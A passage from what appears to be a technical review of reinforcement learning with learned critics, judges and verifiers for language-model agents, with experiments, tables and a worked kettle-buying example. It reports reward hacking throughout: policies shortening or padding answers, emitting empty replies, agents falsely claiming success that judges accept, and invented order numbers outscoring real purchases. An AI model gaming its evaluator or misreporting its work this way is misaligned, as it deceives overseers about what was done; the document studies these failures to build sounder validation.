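For the filter in the kettle example, success rates of 40% before and 70% after would give a bonus of 0.3 times the constant. A poor choice by the judge mostly wastes computation, because any bonus depends on the measured outcomes. Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, ProVer achieved relative gains over GRPO of 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also beat a version of GRPO with an equal number of extra attempts, so the additional data alone doesn't explain the result.

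Ignoring negative differences introduces a bias. Suppose a segment has no effect, the policy succeeds half the time whether it starts before or after the segment, and the trainer runs four continuations from each point. The segment will still get a bonus 36% of the time by luck. Running more continuations reduces the problem but takes more compute.

FOCUS and ProVer need an environment that the trainer can rewind. This is possible with a code repository or a cloned website, but not with a real shop, where the trainer cannot undo orders or keep stock from changing between attempts. Fresh attempts also measure only the reward used in training. If that reward comes from a lenient judge, they estimate the chance of passing the judge, which can be higher than the chance of buying the right item.

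### Rewarding attempts that never finish

If a model can predict the outcome of an unfinished attempt, training could cut the attempt short and save the remaining computation. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this with coding agents in *Before the Rollout Ends*, stopping attempts after 40 turns. A judge scores each partial attempt against criteria written for that task, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or recovered from a wrong lead. The advantage is the score minus the group's average, so only the differences between scores within the group need to be accurate.

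A stronger model writes the criteria by comparing earlier attempts at the same tasks that passed their tests with ones that failed. A search then adjusts the criteria's weights to match the test results, which raised the share of held-out pairs that the scores ordered correctly from 66.4% to 72.9%. The method therefore needs tests before reinforcement learning but not during it. The trainer also discards groups whose fragments the judge can't tell apart, so that normalisation doesn't turn noise into credit.

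In three experiments on different splits of SWE-bench Verified, agents trained this way solved 51.6% of the test tasks on average, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts and real test results. They used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. The 1.9-point gain is too small to show that early rewards are better, but performance didn't drop despite the large reduction in tokens.

This is surprising, because the early scores agreed with the final test results on only about 60 to 65% of pairs during training. Chance also limits how high this agreement can be. If two fragments have true success probabilities of 60% and 40%, and exactly one of the attempts succeeds, the more promising one is the one that succeeds 69% of the time. Agreement of 65% may therefore be close to the best possible for such pairs, or it may reflect a judge that rewards tidy work habits that have little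 effect on success.

If the judge tracks the true probabilities, it would remain useful in longer training as long as its criteria fit the changing policy. But the agent would gradually learn to display certain habits in its first 40 turns if the judge is rewarding those instead, and this training loop has no final outcome that could reveal the error.

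## One frozen network as both reward and value function

When a critic (here always a value function) also supplies the reward, no real outcome corrects its mistakes. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy can still learn this way. The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems in a single written answer, without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents. But the setting isolates the question well because a program can check every answer. The researchers could therefore withhold the true outcomes from training and still compare them with the critic's scores.

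Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to chat models in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. They trained a value model on rated answers, froze it and used it alone to guide policy updates. They argue that without new ratings during training, fitting a critic to a fixed reward model adds no information beyond the original ratings. Their policies matched or beat PPO on chat benchmarks, but chat quality has no exact check that could show where the frozen model went wrong.

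### From labelled to unlabelled training

The method of Li and colleagues, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), has five steps:

1. Imitate. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 long worked solutions, filtered only for format.
2. Practise with labels. They ran PPO for 800 steps, with a program comparing each final answer to the reference. This took 563,200 labelled attempts and trained both a policy and a critic.
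3. Freeze the critic. They took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, and never updated the critic again.
4. Calibrate. They used 512 labelled attempts by that policy to turn the critic's score into a reward of 0 or 1.
5. Train without labels. At each step the policy makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems, the critic scores them, and PPO updates the policy.

"Reward-free" therefore describes only the last step, where the policy still gets a reward, but not from a checker. For comparison, the researchers continued ordinary PPO from the same policy and critic, using the program's verdicts as the reward and letting the critic keep learning.

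Both versions update the policy only once per batch. Of 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 runs with a single update. The runs also differed in other settings, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. Small updates probably also help RFPO by keeping the policy close to the one whose attempts trained the critic.

The frozen critic ranked attempts well. Over attempts by ten versions of the policy, its AUC was 0.84 within single problems and 0.96 with all problems pooled. The pooled AUC also reflects how well the critic tells easy problems from hard ones. After only 256 tokens of an attempt, the pooled AUC was already 0.96, but the AUC within problems was 0.53, close to chance. The AUC within problems rose to 0.84 by 4,096 tokens. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness early in agent tasks.

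### Turning the score into a reward

The critic gives long attempts low scores, and long attempts are less often correct. In a sample of 16,384 attempts, 92% of the shortest tenth were correct, compared with 14% of those at the length limit. But scores also fall with length among attempts with the same outcome. For correct answers, the average score drops from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increases, even before the limit.

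Li and colleagues call this remaining trend a bias. It need not be a forecasting error, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would predict a lower chance of success for long answers if they usually fail. But once the forecast becomes the reward, the policy can raise its score by writing less, without getting more answers right, and length stops being reliable evidence of whether an answer is correct.

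The reward subtracts a length correction and then applies a threshold:

$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(\tau) - b(n) > \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v(\tau)$ is the critic's estimate at the last token of the attempt, $n$ is the attempt's length, $b(n)$ is the correction and $\eta$ is the threshold. To find $b(n)$, the researchers split the 512 calibration attempts into ten groups by length. For each group, they measured the difference between the average score of its correct attempts and the average for correct attempts across all ten groups, did the same for incorrect attempts, and averaged the two differences. If long attempts score 0.10 too low by this measure, a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.55.

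The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.5215 so that the reward accepts 53.5% of the calibration attempts, the same share as the program. The two agreed on 93.4% of these attempts. Because the acceptance rates match, there were as many wrongly accepted attempts as wrongly rejected ones, and about 6% of the rewarded attempts were wrong. Agreement may be a little lower on new attempts, because the researchers measured it on the same attempts they used to fit the rule.

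With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of the token written after history $h_t$ is

$$A_t = \hat{R}(\tau) - V(h_t)$$

before PPO normalises it over the batch. The same network produces both terms, but its errors don't cancel, because a baseline can't offset an undeserved reward on average.

The critic may add little as a baseline in RFPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on mathematics problems, GRPO caught up with a lightly bootstrapped version of PPO once each update used 256 attempts. RFPO uses 1,024, so its results mainly test the critic as a reward.

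### A small gain, mostly matched

After 300 steps, the researchers tested the policies on three sets of competition mathematics problems (two from AIME, one from AMC) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
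| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| PPO, all labels | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| RFPO, labels for half the attempts | 22.7 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| RFPO, no labels | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

RFPO came within 0.7 points of PPO, but PPO itself is only 1.8 points above the starting policy. Each AIME set has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average, so reliably solving two AIME problems that the policy never solved before would add 1.7 points. We can conclude from these scores that RFPO did no serious damage, but we can hardly establish whether it learned as much as PPO, or anything at all. The last row also comes from one of three unlabelled runs, and its AMC score is below the starting policy's.

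Results on the training problems suggest that RFPO learned less than PPO. PPO raised the share of correct attempts from 52.2% to 55.8% over 300 steps, while the unlabelled runs went from about 52% to between 53% and 54%.

The starting policy had already been trained for 700 steps of PPO with labels, which had raised its average on the four test sets from 35.5% to 40.0%. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen critic can take over late in training, when there is little left to gain, but not that one could guide a weak policy through most of its improvement.

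Freezing the critic cut the time per training step from 582 seconds to 421, and the compute for 300 steps from 388 GPU-hours to 281. Producing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, although the same run produced the starting policy.

### What happened without the threshold

Before settling on this reward, the researchers used the critic's raw score as the reward. The policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Validation accuracy, averaged over AIME 2026 and AMC 2023, fell by 17 points over the same period and by 32 points by step 230, while the gap between the average score and the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. That run used an earlier policy and critic and a higher length limit. When the researchers repeated it with the final policy and critic, answers still shrank, but by a smaller 35% in 87 steps.

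They then kept the continuous score and applied the length correction to different degrees. The first column gives the size of the correction relative to the usual difference in score between correct and incorrect attempts:

| Strength of correction | Best AIME 2026 result | Final result | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
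| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The starting policy scored 21.2% in this test, and PPO with labels reached 25.0% at best. With the strongest correction, the continuous reward did better than PPO for a while and then fell well below the starting score. Its peak comes from a single evaluation, with 70 of 240 answers correct, compared with 60 for PPO's best. Even after an adjustment for picking the highest of many noisy results, this peak stayed above those of the runs with a threshold, so the critic's finer distinctions may contain useful information. No run with a continuous reward kept a large gain.

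During the decline, the policy learned to repeat its conclusion. The average number of times an answer stated its result rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of answers that never finished reasoning rose from 25% to 91%. The usual warning signs were missing, and only the held-out problems showed that the policy was getting worse. The average raw score stayed within 7.5 percentage points of the true success rate throughout, and accuracy in samples of 256 training attempts rose from 43% at the start to 50% at step 250.

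### Why the threshold helped

Under a continuous reward, an attempt that scores 0.80 earns another 0.15 if a change in length raises its score to 0.95. With the threshold, both versions earn 1, so the policy gains nothing from the change. This matters because, even after the length correction, longer correct answers still tend to score lower and longer incorrect answers tend to score higher.

The threshold doesn't entirely remove the incentive to exploit the critic. Near the cut-off, the incentive is stronger, because raising a corrected score from 0.50 to 0.53 now adds a full point to the reward instead of 0.03. Without the length correction, answers still shrank by 20% in 100 steps under a simple threshold of 0.6, and accuracy drifted down by 4 points. With both the threshold and the correction, length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all three unlabelled runs, which lasted 310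 to 378 steps.

Capping a learned reward had already helped in mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for each reasoning step as well as for the final answer. The policy collected extra reward by adding trivial steps, eventually single words and emoji. Limiting the total reward for steps made training more stable.

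### Attempts that run out of room

RFPO can reward an attempt that hasn't reached a final answer, because its critic can score unfinished attempts. In the main runs, about 27% of attempts hit the limit of 5,120 tokens. When the limit was lowered to 4,096 tokens and the correction and threshold were refitted, about half of the attempts were unfinished. RFPO's validation accuracy still averaged 47.6% over the run, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit and 48.3% for PPO with 5,120 tokens. The lead over PPO may be chance, since there was one run of each. A plausible explanation is that the checking program fails most unfinished attempts, including promising ones, which pushes the policy to write less, while the critic can reward the promising ones.

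A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short. Only 0.7% of the starting policy's attempts finished, and 21% of those that scored above 0.5215 were correct. In a training run with this limit, the share of correct attempts rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but validation accuracy, measured with a limit of 12,288 tokens, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The policy got better at answering within 1,024 tokens but worse at problems that need more.

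The critic may not have caused this failure. The run used the raw score, without the correction or the threshold. The researchers also didn't train a policy on real verdicts under the same limit, and that policy might have learned to rush too.

A check that took less compute would have missed the problem. When the researchers cut attempts written with plenty of room to 1,024 tokens, 88% of those scoring above the threshold counted as correct. This is probably because the critic predicts whether an attempt will succeed if it continues. That prediction is useful for attempts that did continue, but under a real limit the attempt ends at 1,024 tokens.

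### Stable ranking, drifting reward

As the policy changes, a frozen critic has to score attempts unlike those it was trained on. In two of the three unlabelled runs, Li and colleagues measured the critic's AUC on the policy's own attempts over 310 steps and found no significant trend. The estimated change was between −0.006 and +0.001 per 100 steps.

These AUCs appear to pool all problems, which makes them a weak test. About 90% of the variation in the critic's scores at 5,120 tokens comes from differences between problems, so the pooled AUC could stay high even if the critic got worse at comparing attempts at the same problem. In the continuous run that peaked at 29.2% and ended at 16.2%, the AUC was still 0.93 at step 250. The policy also changed little in the stable runs, so they don't show how well the critic would work under stronger optimisation.

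The reward did drift. At the start, the share of attempts it accepted was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The share of correct attempts had risen by only one or two points, so most of the increase in reward didn't come from more correct answers. The AUC can stay stable despite this drift because more scores can pass the fixed threshold without their order changing. The best threshold for the raw score moved between 0.33 and 0.64 during training.

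A frozen critic can fail much faster when training follows its gradient directly. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a 105-million-parameter model that refines a whole answer as a set of numbers before converting it into words. This let them differentiate the critic's score with respect to the answer and push the model in the direction that raised the score fastest. With the critic frozen, true success on training puzzles fell from 78% to zero while the score kept rising, and final test accuracy was 0.5%. When they kept refitting the critic's output layers to fresh outcomes, final test accuracy was 57.5%. Both runs began with the same critic, so its initial accuracy can't explain the difference. RFPO trains its policy only on whether each attempt passed, which gives the policy much less information about the critic's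 weak points.

Some real labels can also limit the drift. In the RFPO run that used the program's verdict for a random half of the attempts, the final excess was 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on the attempts that the critic scored. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that far fewer labels can help. When a model that scores reasoning steps provided the only reward, the policy eventually learned to earn high scores with empty replies or phrases such as "Thank you". True answers for about 10% of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment, although another run with twice the weight on the learned reward collapsed.

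## Why accuracy on held-out trajectories does not guarantee a safe training signal

Developers usually validate an evaluator by measuring its error rate on held-out labelled trajectories. That error rate applies to the policies that produced those trajectories. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether they succeeded or the evaluator misjudged them. The share of misjudged attempts can therefore grow during training even though the evaluator stays the same.

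Part of the problem is ordinary distribution shift, which affects any model whose inputs change after training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that more data doesn't necessarily solve it. An evaluator that can't represent the true reward exactly learns the approximation that best fits its training data. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would fit better, so even with unlimited data from the first policy, the gradient can be wrong later in training. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the evaluator's own scores determine how the policy changes.

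### A worked example

Suppose that attempts at the kettle task fall into three classes:

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 30% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary failure | 69.9% | 0.1 |
| Rare failure | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The rare failure might be an attempt that ends with an invented order number. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the evaluator classifies 99.9% of attempts correctly. Its AUC is 0.999. A validation set of 500 attempts has a 61% chance of containing no rare failures.

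Now train a policy on this score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as their probabilities for the same trajectories diverge. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[s(\tau)\right] - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $s(\tau)$ is the score. A larger $k$ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. The best policy is

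$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{k s(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the objective equals $\left(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right)/k$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) draws out what this means for validation. The trained policy's behaviour is the starting policy's behaviour with each trajectory weighted by $e^{ks}$, whereas an ordinary validation set gives every trajectory the same weight.

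Applying these weights to the three classes gives:

| $k$ | Average score | Real successes | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 94% | 6% |
| 57 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1% | 99% |

At first, optimisation removes the ordinary failures, as the developer wants. Beyond about $k = 10$, it can raise the score only by replacing successes scored 0.9 with failures scored 1.0. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only scores would pick the policy that almost never buys the kettle.

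A stronger KL penalty would prevent this, but the right strength depends on errors that nobody has found yet. Making the rare failure a thousand times rarer at the start only about doubles the pressure needed for it to match the successes. If it began at one attempt in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would match them at $k = 126$ instead of $k = 57$.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy can be relied on. It treats the score as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the starting policy and without becoming more useful. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's attempts gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that makes such attempts 1% of the time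 raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.1.

If the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. A search found nonsense that scored well on one of them, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13.35 units and average reward by only 0.026.

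Keeping scores between 0 and 1 rules out the catastrophic failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause. The worked example still goes wrong because the evaluator's error is not independent of success, and its largest overestimate is for a failure. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption too.

### Rounding the score to 0 or 1

Suppose the developer rounds the score, so that scores above 0.5 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The successes and the rare failure then earn the same reward, so optimisation multiplies both by $e^k$. Their ratio stays at 300 to 1 for any $k$, and the success rate approaches 99.7%. This is an idealised version of what the threshold did for RFPO.

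The protection depends on the example's assumptions that the penalty stays in place, the policy reaches the optimum, no new kinds of behaviour appear, and every success passes. Any of these can fail. Without a penalty, any mixture of successes and accepted failures earns the same reward, so the ratio need not stay at 300 to 1. Any other term in the reward can also favour one over the other. For example, even a small bonus for short attempts would favour inventing an order number over buying a kettle, because it takes fewer steps.

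The proportion of rewarded trajectories that are failures differs between tasks. If the policy can't do a task at all, training rewards only the rare failures that the evaluator mistakes for successes. Because the policy uses the same weights for every task, the behavior this reinforces can spread to the others.

Rejected successes are a less obvious weakness. Suppose the evaluator accepts only 85% of successes, in a way the policy can't predict, but always accepts the invented order number. A success then earns an average reward of 0.85, while the rare failure earns 1. The failure becomes as common as success at $k = 38$, sooner than with the original continuous score.

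When errors are random, 0/1 rewards can tolerate many of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO the gap between the average advantage of good and bad attempts is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and

$$J = \text{share of successes accepted} - \text{share of failures accepted}$$

Learning works if $J$ is positive, stalls if it is zero and reverses if it is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this kind of noise on a coding policy by flipping test verdicts at random. The policy's peak test reward was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with coin-toss verdicts. Most of these figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

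But $J$ averages over all failures, and a policy can move towards one kind. In the example with rejected successes, $J$ could be close to 0.85 even though the invented order number earns more than a real purchase. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with errors that gave too much reward as with errors that gave too little.

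Results from real test suites are somewhat reassuring about the 0/1 case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models against suites that sometimes passed faulty programs. The faulty programs' share of the reward stayed flat in two families and fell in the third. However, the overall average hid that the undeserved rewards were concentrated on certain tasks and that close to half of them went to programs with real bugs.

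### Two verifiers that selected equally well

*SWE-RM* compares two early versions of its evaluator for coding agents, verifiers A and B. They performed almost identically in best-of-n selection.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-n selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | |
| Calibration error | A third of B's | |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
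| Successes to failures in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents in training data | Several | Claude only |
| Sources of tasks | Several | SWE-rebench |
| Effect as a reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Selection tests only whether the top-scoring attempt is a success, and it applies limited pressure. In the worked example, picking the best of 32 attempts would produce a success 97% of the time, and the developer would need about 700 attempts per task before the rare failure was picked half the time. In reinforcement learning, the pressure accumulates because each update starts from a policy that earlier scores have changed.

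*SWE-RM* attributes the difference to AUC and calibration. Its argument about AUC is straightforward: whenever a failure outscores a success, the update favours the wrong attempt. Its argument about calibration goes too far. It holds that calibrated scores give the same average gradient as the true outcomes, but an evaluator that gives every attempt the policy's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, and the policy learns nothing from identical scores. For the gradient to be right on average, with $c(\tau)$ equal to 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, the errors must satisfy

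$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(s(\tau) - c(\tau)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] = 0$$

Calibration guarantees only that errors average to zero among attempts with the same score. If 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 succeed, training can still shift the policy towards attempts like the 30% that fail.

The comparison also does not show which property caused the collapse. The verifiers differ in label ratio, agents and task sources at once, and the paper shows one training curve for each. The AUC pools attempts at all 500 tasks, so part of the gap may come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. The experiment does establish that the usual selection test failed to distinguish a usable reward from an unusable one.

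Calibration can survive training, at least under mild conditions. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI. They calibrated it on 1,024 mathematics answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.074, and the average reward stayed four to six points below the true success rate. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same result as training with a reward based on the correct answers.

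When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the same judge became overconfident. It gave an average success probability of 0.28 when the true rate was 0.17, and the policy gained 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 from training on the correct answers. Changing the problems worsened the judge's calibration more than the change in the policy had, although 100 steps with a much larger judge is not a hard test of how policy changes affect calibration.

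Another judge, built on the same underlying language model, had almost twice the calibration error, at 0.141. The policy it trained reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. This judge ranked answers nearly as well as the other (AUC of 0.943 against 0.956), so ranking may have mattered more than calibration in the collapse with verifier B.

### New tasks and new agents

Wang and colleagues trained critics only on benchmark attempts. These critics predicted whether users merged the agent's work with an AUC of 0.48, and whether its code survived with an AUC of 0.45, both slightly below chance. On SWE-bench, where tests determine success as they did in the training data, the AUC was 0.59.

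Even with that modest AUC, the critic was not useful for selection. The researchers took four attempts at each task by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by one on Claude Opus 4.5. They kept the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Picking one of the eight attempts at random solved 57.9% of these tasks. The last two columns show the change from random selection, in percentage points, when the critic chose among one agent's four attempts.

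| Critic's training | SWE-bench AUC | Solved, best of 8 | Sonnet 4.5 only | Opus 4.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.59 | 45.6% | +3.9 | −8.8 |
| Real work, success labels only | 0.62 | 63.6% | +7.0 | −8.1 |
| Real work, rubrics, exact share of code surviving | 0.62 | 45.6% | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Real work, rubrics, all code surviving or not | 0.62 | 73.8% | +3.9 | +2.6 |

Three critics have the same AUC, yet their selections solve between 45.6% and 73.8% of the tasks. This difference of about 42 tasks is far too large to be due to chance. The AUCs are calculated over all tasks pooled together, which may explain the mismatch.

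The critic trained to predict the exact share of surviving code did about as well as random selection when choosing among a single agent's attempts, but 12.3 points worse than random when choosing among all eight attempts. It probably gives higher scores to the style of the agent that did worse on these tasks. A test with only one agent would not reveal such a preference, but reinforcement learning could reward a policy for adopting that style.

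The critic trained only on success labels improved results with Sonnet 4.5 and worsened them with Opus 4.5. Each change can be at most about a dozen tasks, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the gap between critics of equal AUC. But a developer who had tested this critic only on Sonnet 4.5 would have had no reason to expect it to worsen results with another model from the same company.

### How often web judges accept failures

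When a judge accepts a failed attempt, training reinforces the failure, and judges of web agents make this error often. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels of 1,302 trajectories by four agents on five benchmarks. No judge reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts. One rule rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of the name "Acadia National Park" alone.

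These averages conceal large differences between tasks. A judge based on GPT-4o had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, and 63.0% on its harder successor, WorkArena++. The errors also depended on the agent. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts and the same judge gave these success rates:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Overestimate (points) |
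|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 |

The judge scores Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts score it nine points lower. If training moved a policy from behaving like the GPT-4o agent to behaving like the Qwen agent, its reward would rise and its real success rate would fall.

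Some of the judge's errors came from accepting what the agent wrote about its own work. In one case, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column, but the agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge accepted both claims. A policy controls its own statements completely, so it can learn to exploit these errors much more easily than ones that depend on an unusual web page.

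*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares three judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The researchers' own experts labelled the first set of 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled the second set of 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. Each cell gives the rate on the 140 attempts, then on the 106.

| Judge | Language model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
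|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The older judges had scored much higher in earlier validation. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of attempts in its original test, but on only 67% and 48% here. WebJudge's agreement fell from 85.7% to 72% and 64%. WebJudge is Online-Mind2Web's own judge, and the smaller set uses that benchmark's tasks, but the agent and annotators were new. Some of the drop may reflect stricter labelling rather than worse judging.

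With a newer language model, both older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The researchers' Universal Verifier avoids most of the false positives by writing criteria for the task before it receives the attempt, then looking for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It still rejects nearly a third of real successes. The published rates imply that only about one in six of the Online-Mind2Web attempts succeeded, so even though the verifier accepts only 8% of failures, nearly four in ten of the attempts it accepts are failures.

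Better agents may be harder to judge. The researchers also rescored attempts on three benchmarks with the Universal Verifier and treated its verdicts as correct. By this standard, the benchmarks' own judges accepted 23% to 60% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% to 72% of those by an agent based on GPT-5, and the rate was higher for the GPT-5 agent on every benchmark. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because a stronger agent has more real successes that the Universal Verifier could mislabel as failures. But *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar pattern for another verifier, whose detection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. If the same happens as a policy improves, an evaluator validated before training will be least reliable near the end of training.

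### A judge tuned on 15 repositories

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with a small set of human labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, did this for a judge that rates code quality on a five-point scale. Its ratings matched the reference exactly for 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% (28) of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, only about 16 of the other 39 matched.

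Some of the fall may come from errors in the reference ratings, because people rated only 15 of the repositories. Another language model, which Wahi had tuned to match the human ratings, rated the other 39, and some mismatches may be that model's errors rather than the judge's. But five rounds of revising the judge's instructions raised its matches on the full set of 54 only from 25 to 28, a much smaller improvement than the 80% suggests.

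In an earlier version of the tuning process, an automated optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained any ratings. The software filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. Since 3 is close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the instructions containing the placeholder as the best. This was a search over prompts, with no reinforcement learning, but choosing among many versions of an evaluator by their validation score is also a form of optimisation, and it can exploit flaws in the validation.

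### What validation should vary

A test that resembles the intended training would change four things:

- The task. Hold out whole kinds of task as well as individual attempts, and report the false-positive rate for each kind. Include some tasks that nobody can complete, such as buying a kettle from a shop that sells none. If the correct result is defined as a purchase, every accepted attempt is an error, and finding it takes no expert labels.

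- The agent model. Leave at least one agent out of the evaluator's training data, preferably a stronger one, and check whether the evaluator ranks agents in the same order as people do. Mixing attempts by several agents at the same task can expose a preference for one agent's style.

- The training stage. Collect new labels for attempts by later versions of the policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record can't replace them, because the same prompts, responses and verdicts are compatible with different facts about which responses were correct. The labels need not be numerous to catch a large problem. If 5% of accepted attempts are failures, a random sample of 100 will include at least one more than 99% of the time.

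- The optimisation pressure. Check the highest-scoring attempts separately, and increase the number from which they come. In the worked example, a reviewer who read the ten best of 10,000 attempts would typically find only failures. This covers only behaviour that the policy already shows, so the test should also include a short training run scored against a gold measure. Such runs have exposed evaluators that did well on fixed data: a policy exploited an accurate mathematics verifier until training collapsed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found some exploitation even with a verifier that agreed with its reference panel 92% of the time.

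## How policies come to exploit evaluators, and what limits it

An early experiment with a web-browsing agent suggested that a reward model can be more useful for choosing between answers than as a training target. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with a text browser, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. It then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and, separately, to provide the reward for PPO. Compared with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, people preferred the selected answers 68% of the time and the PPO-trained model's answers 58% of the time. Combining PPO with selection gave little benefit over selection alone.

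This doesn't prove that PPO exploited the reward model, because selection had other advantages. It made 64 attempts at each question, so it used far more computation per answer, and it could judge in hindsight which websites had been worth visiting. But the researchers also noted that the reward model's training data came mostly from the fine-tuned model and from selection, so the reward model may have been less reliable on the kind of answer that PPO produced. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted human preferences well for selected answers, but the researchers considered it reliable only for answers produced without reinforcement learning.

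### The rise and fall of real reward

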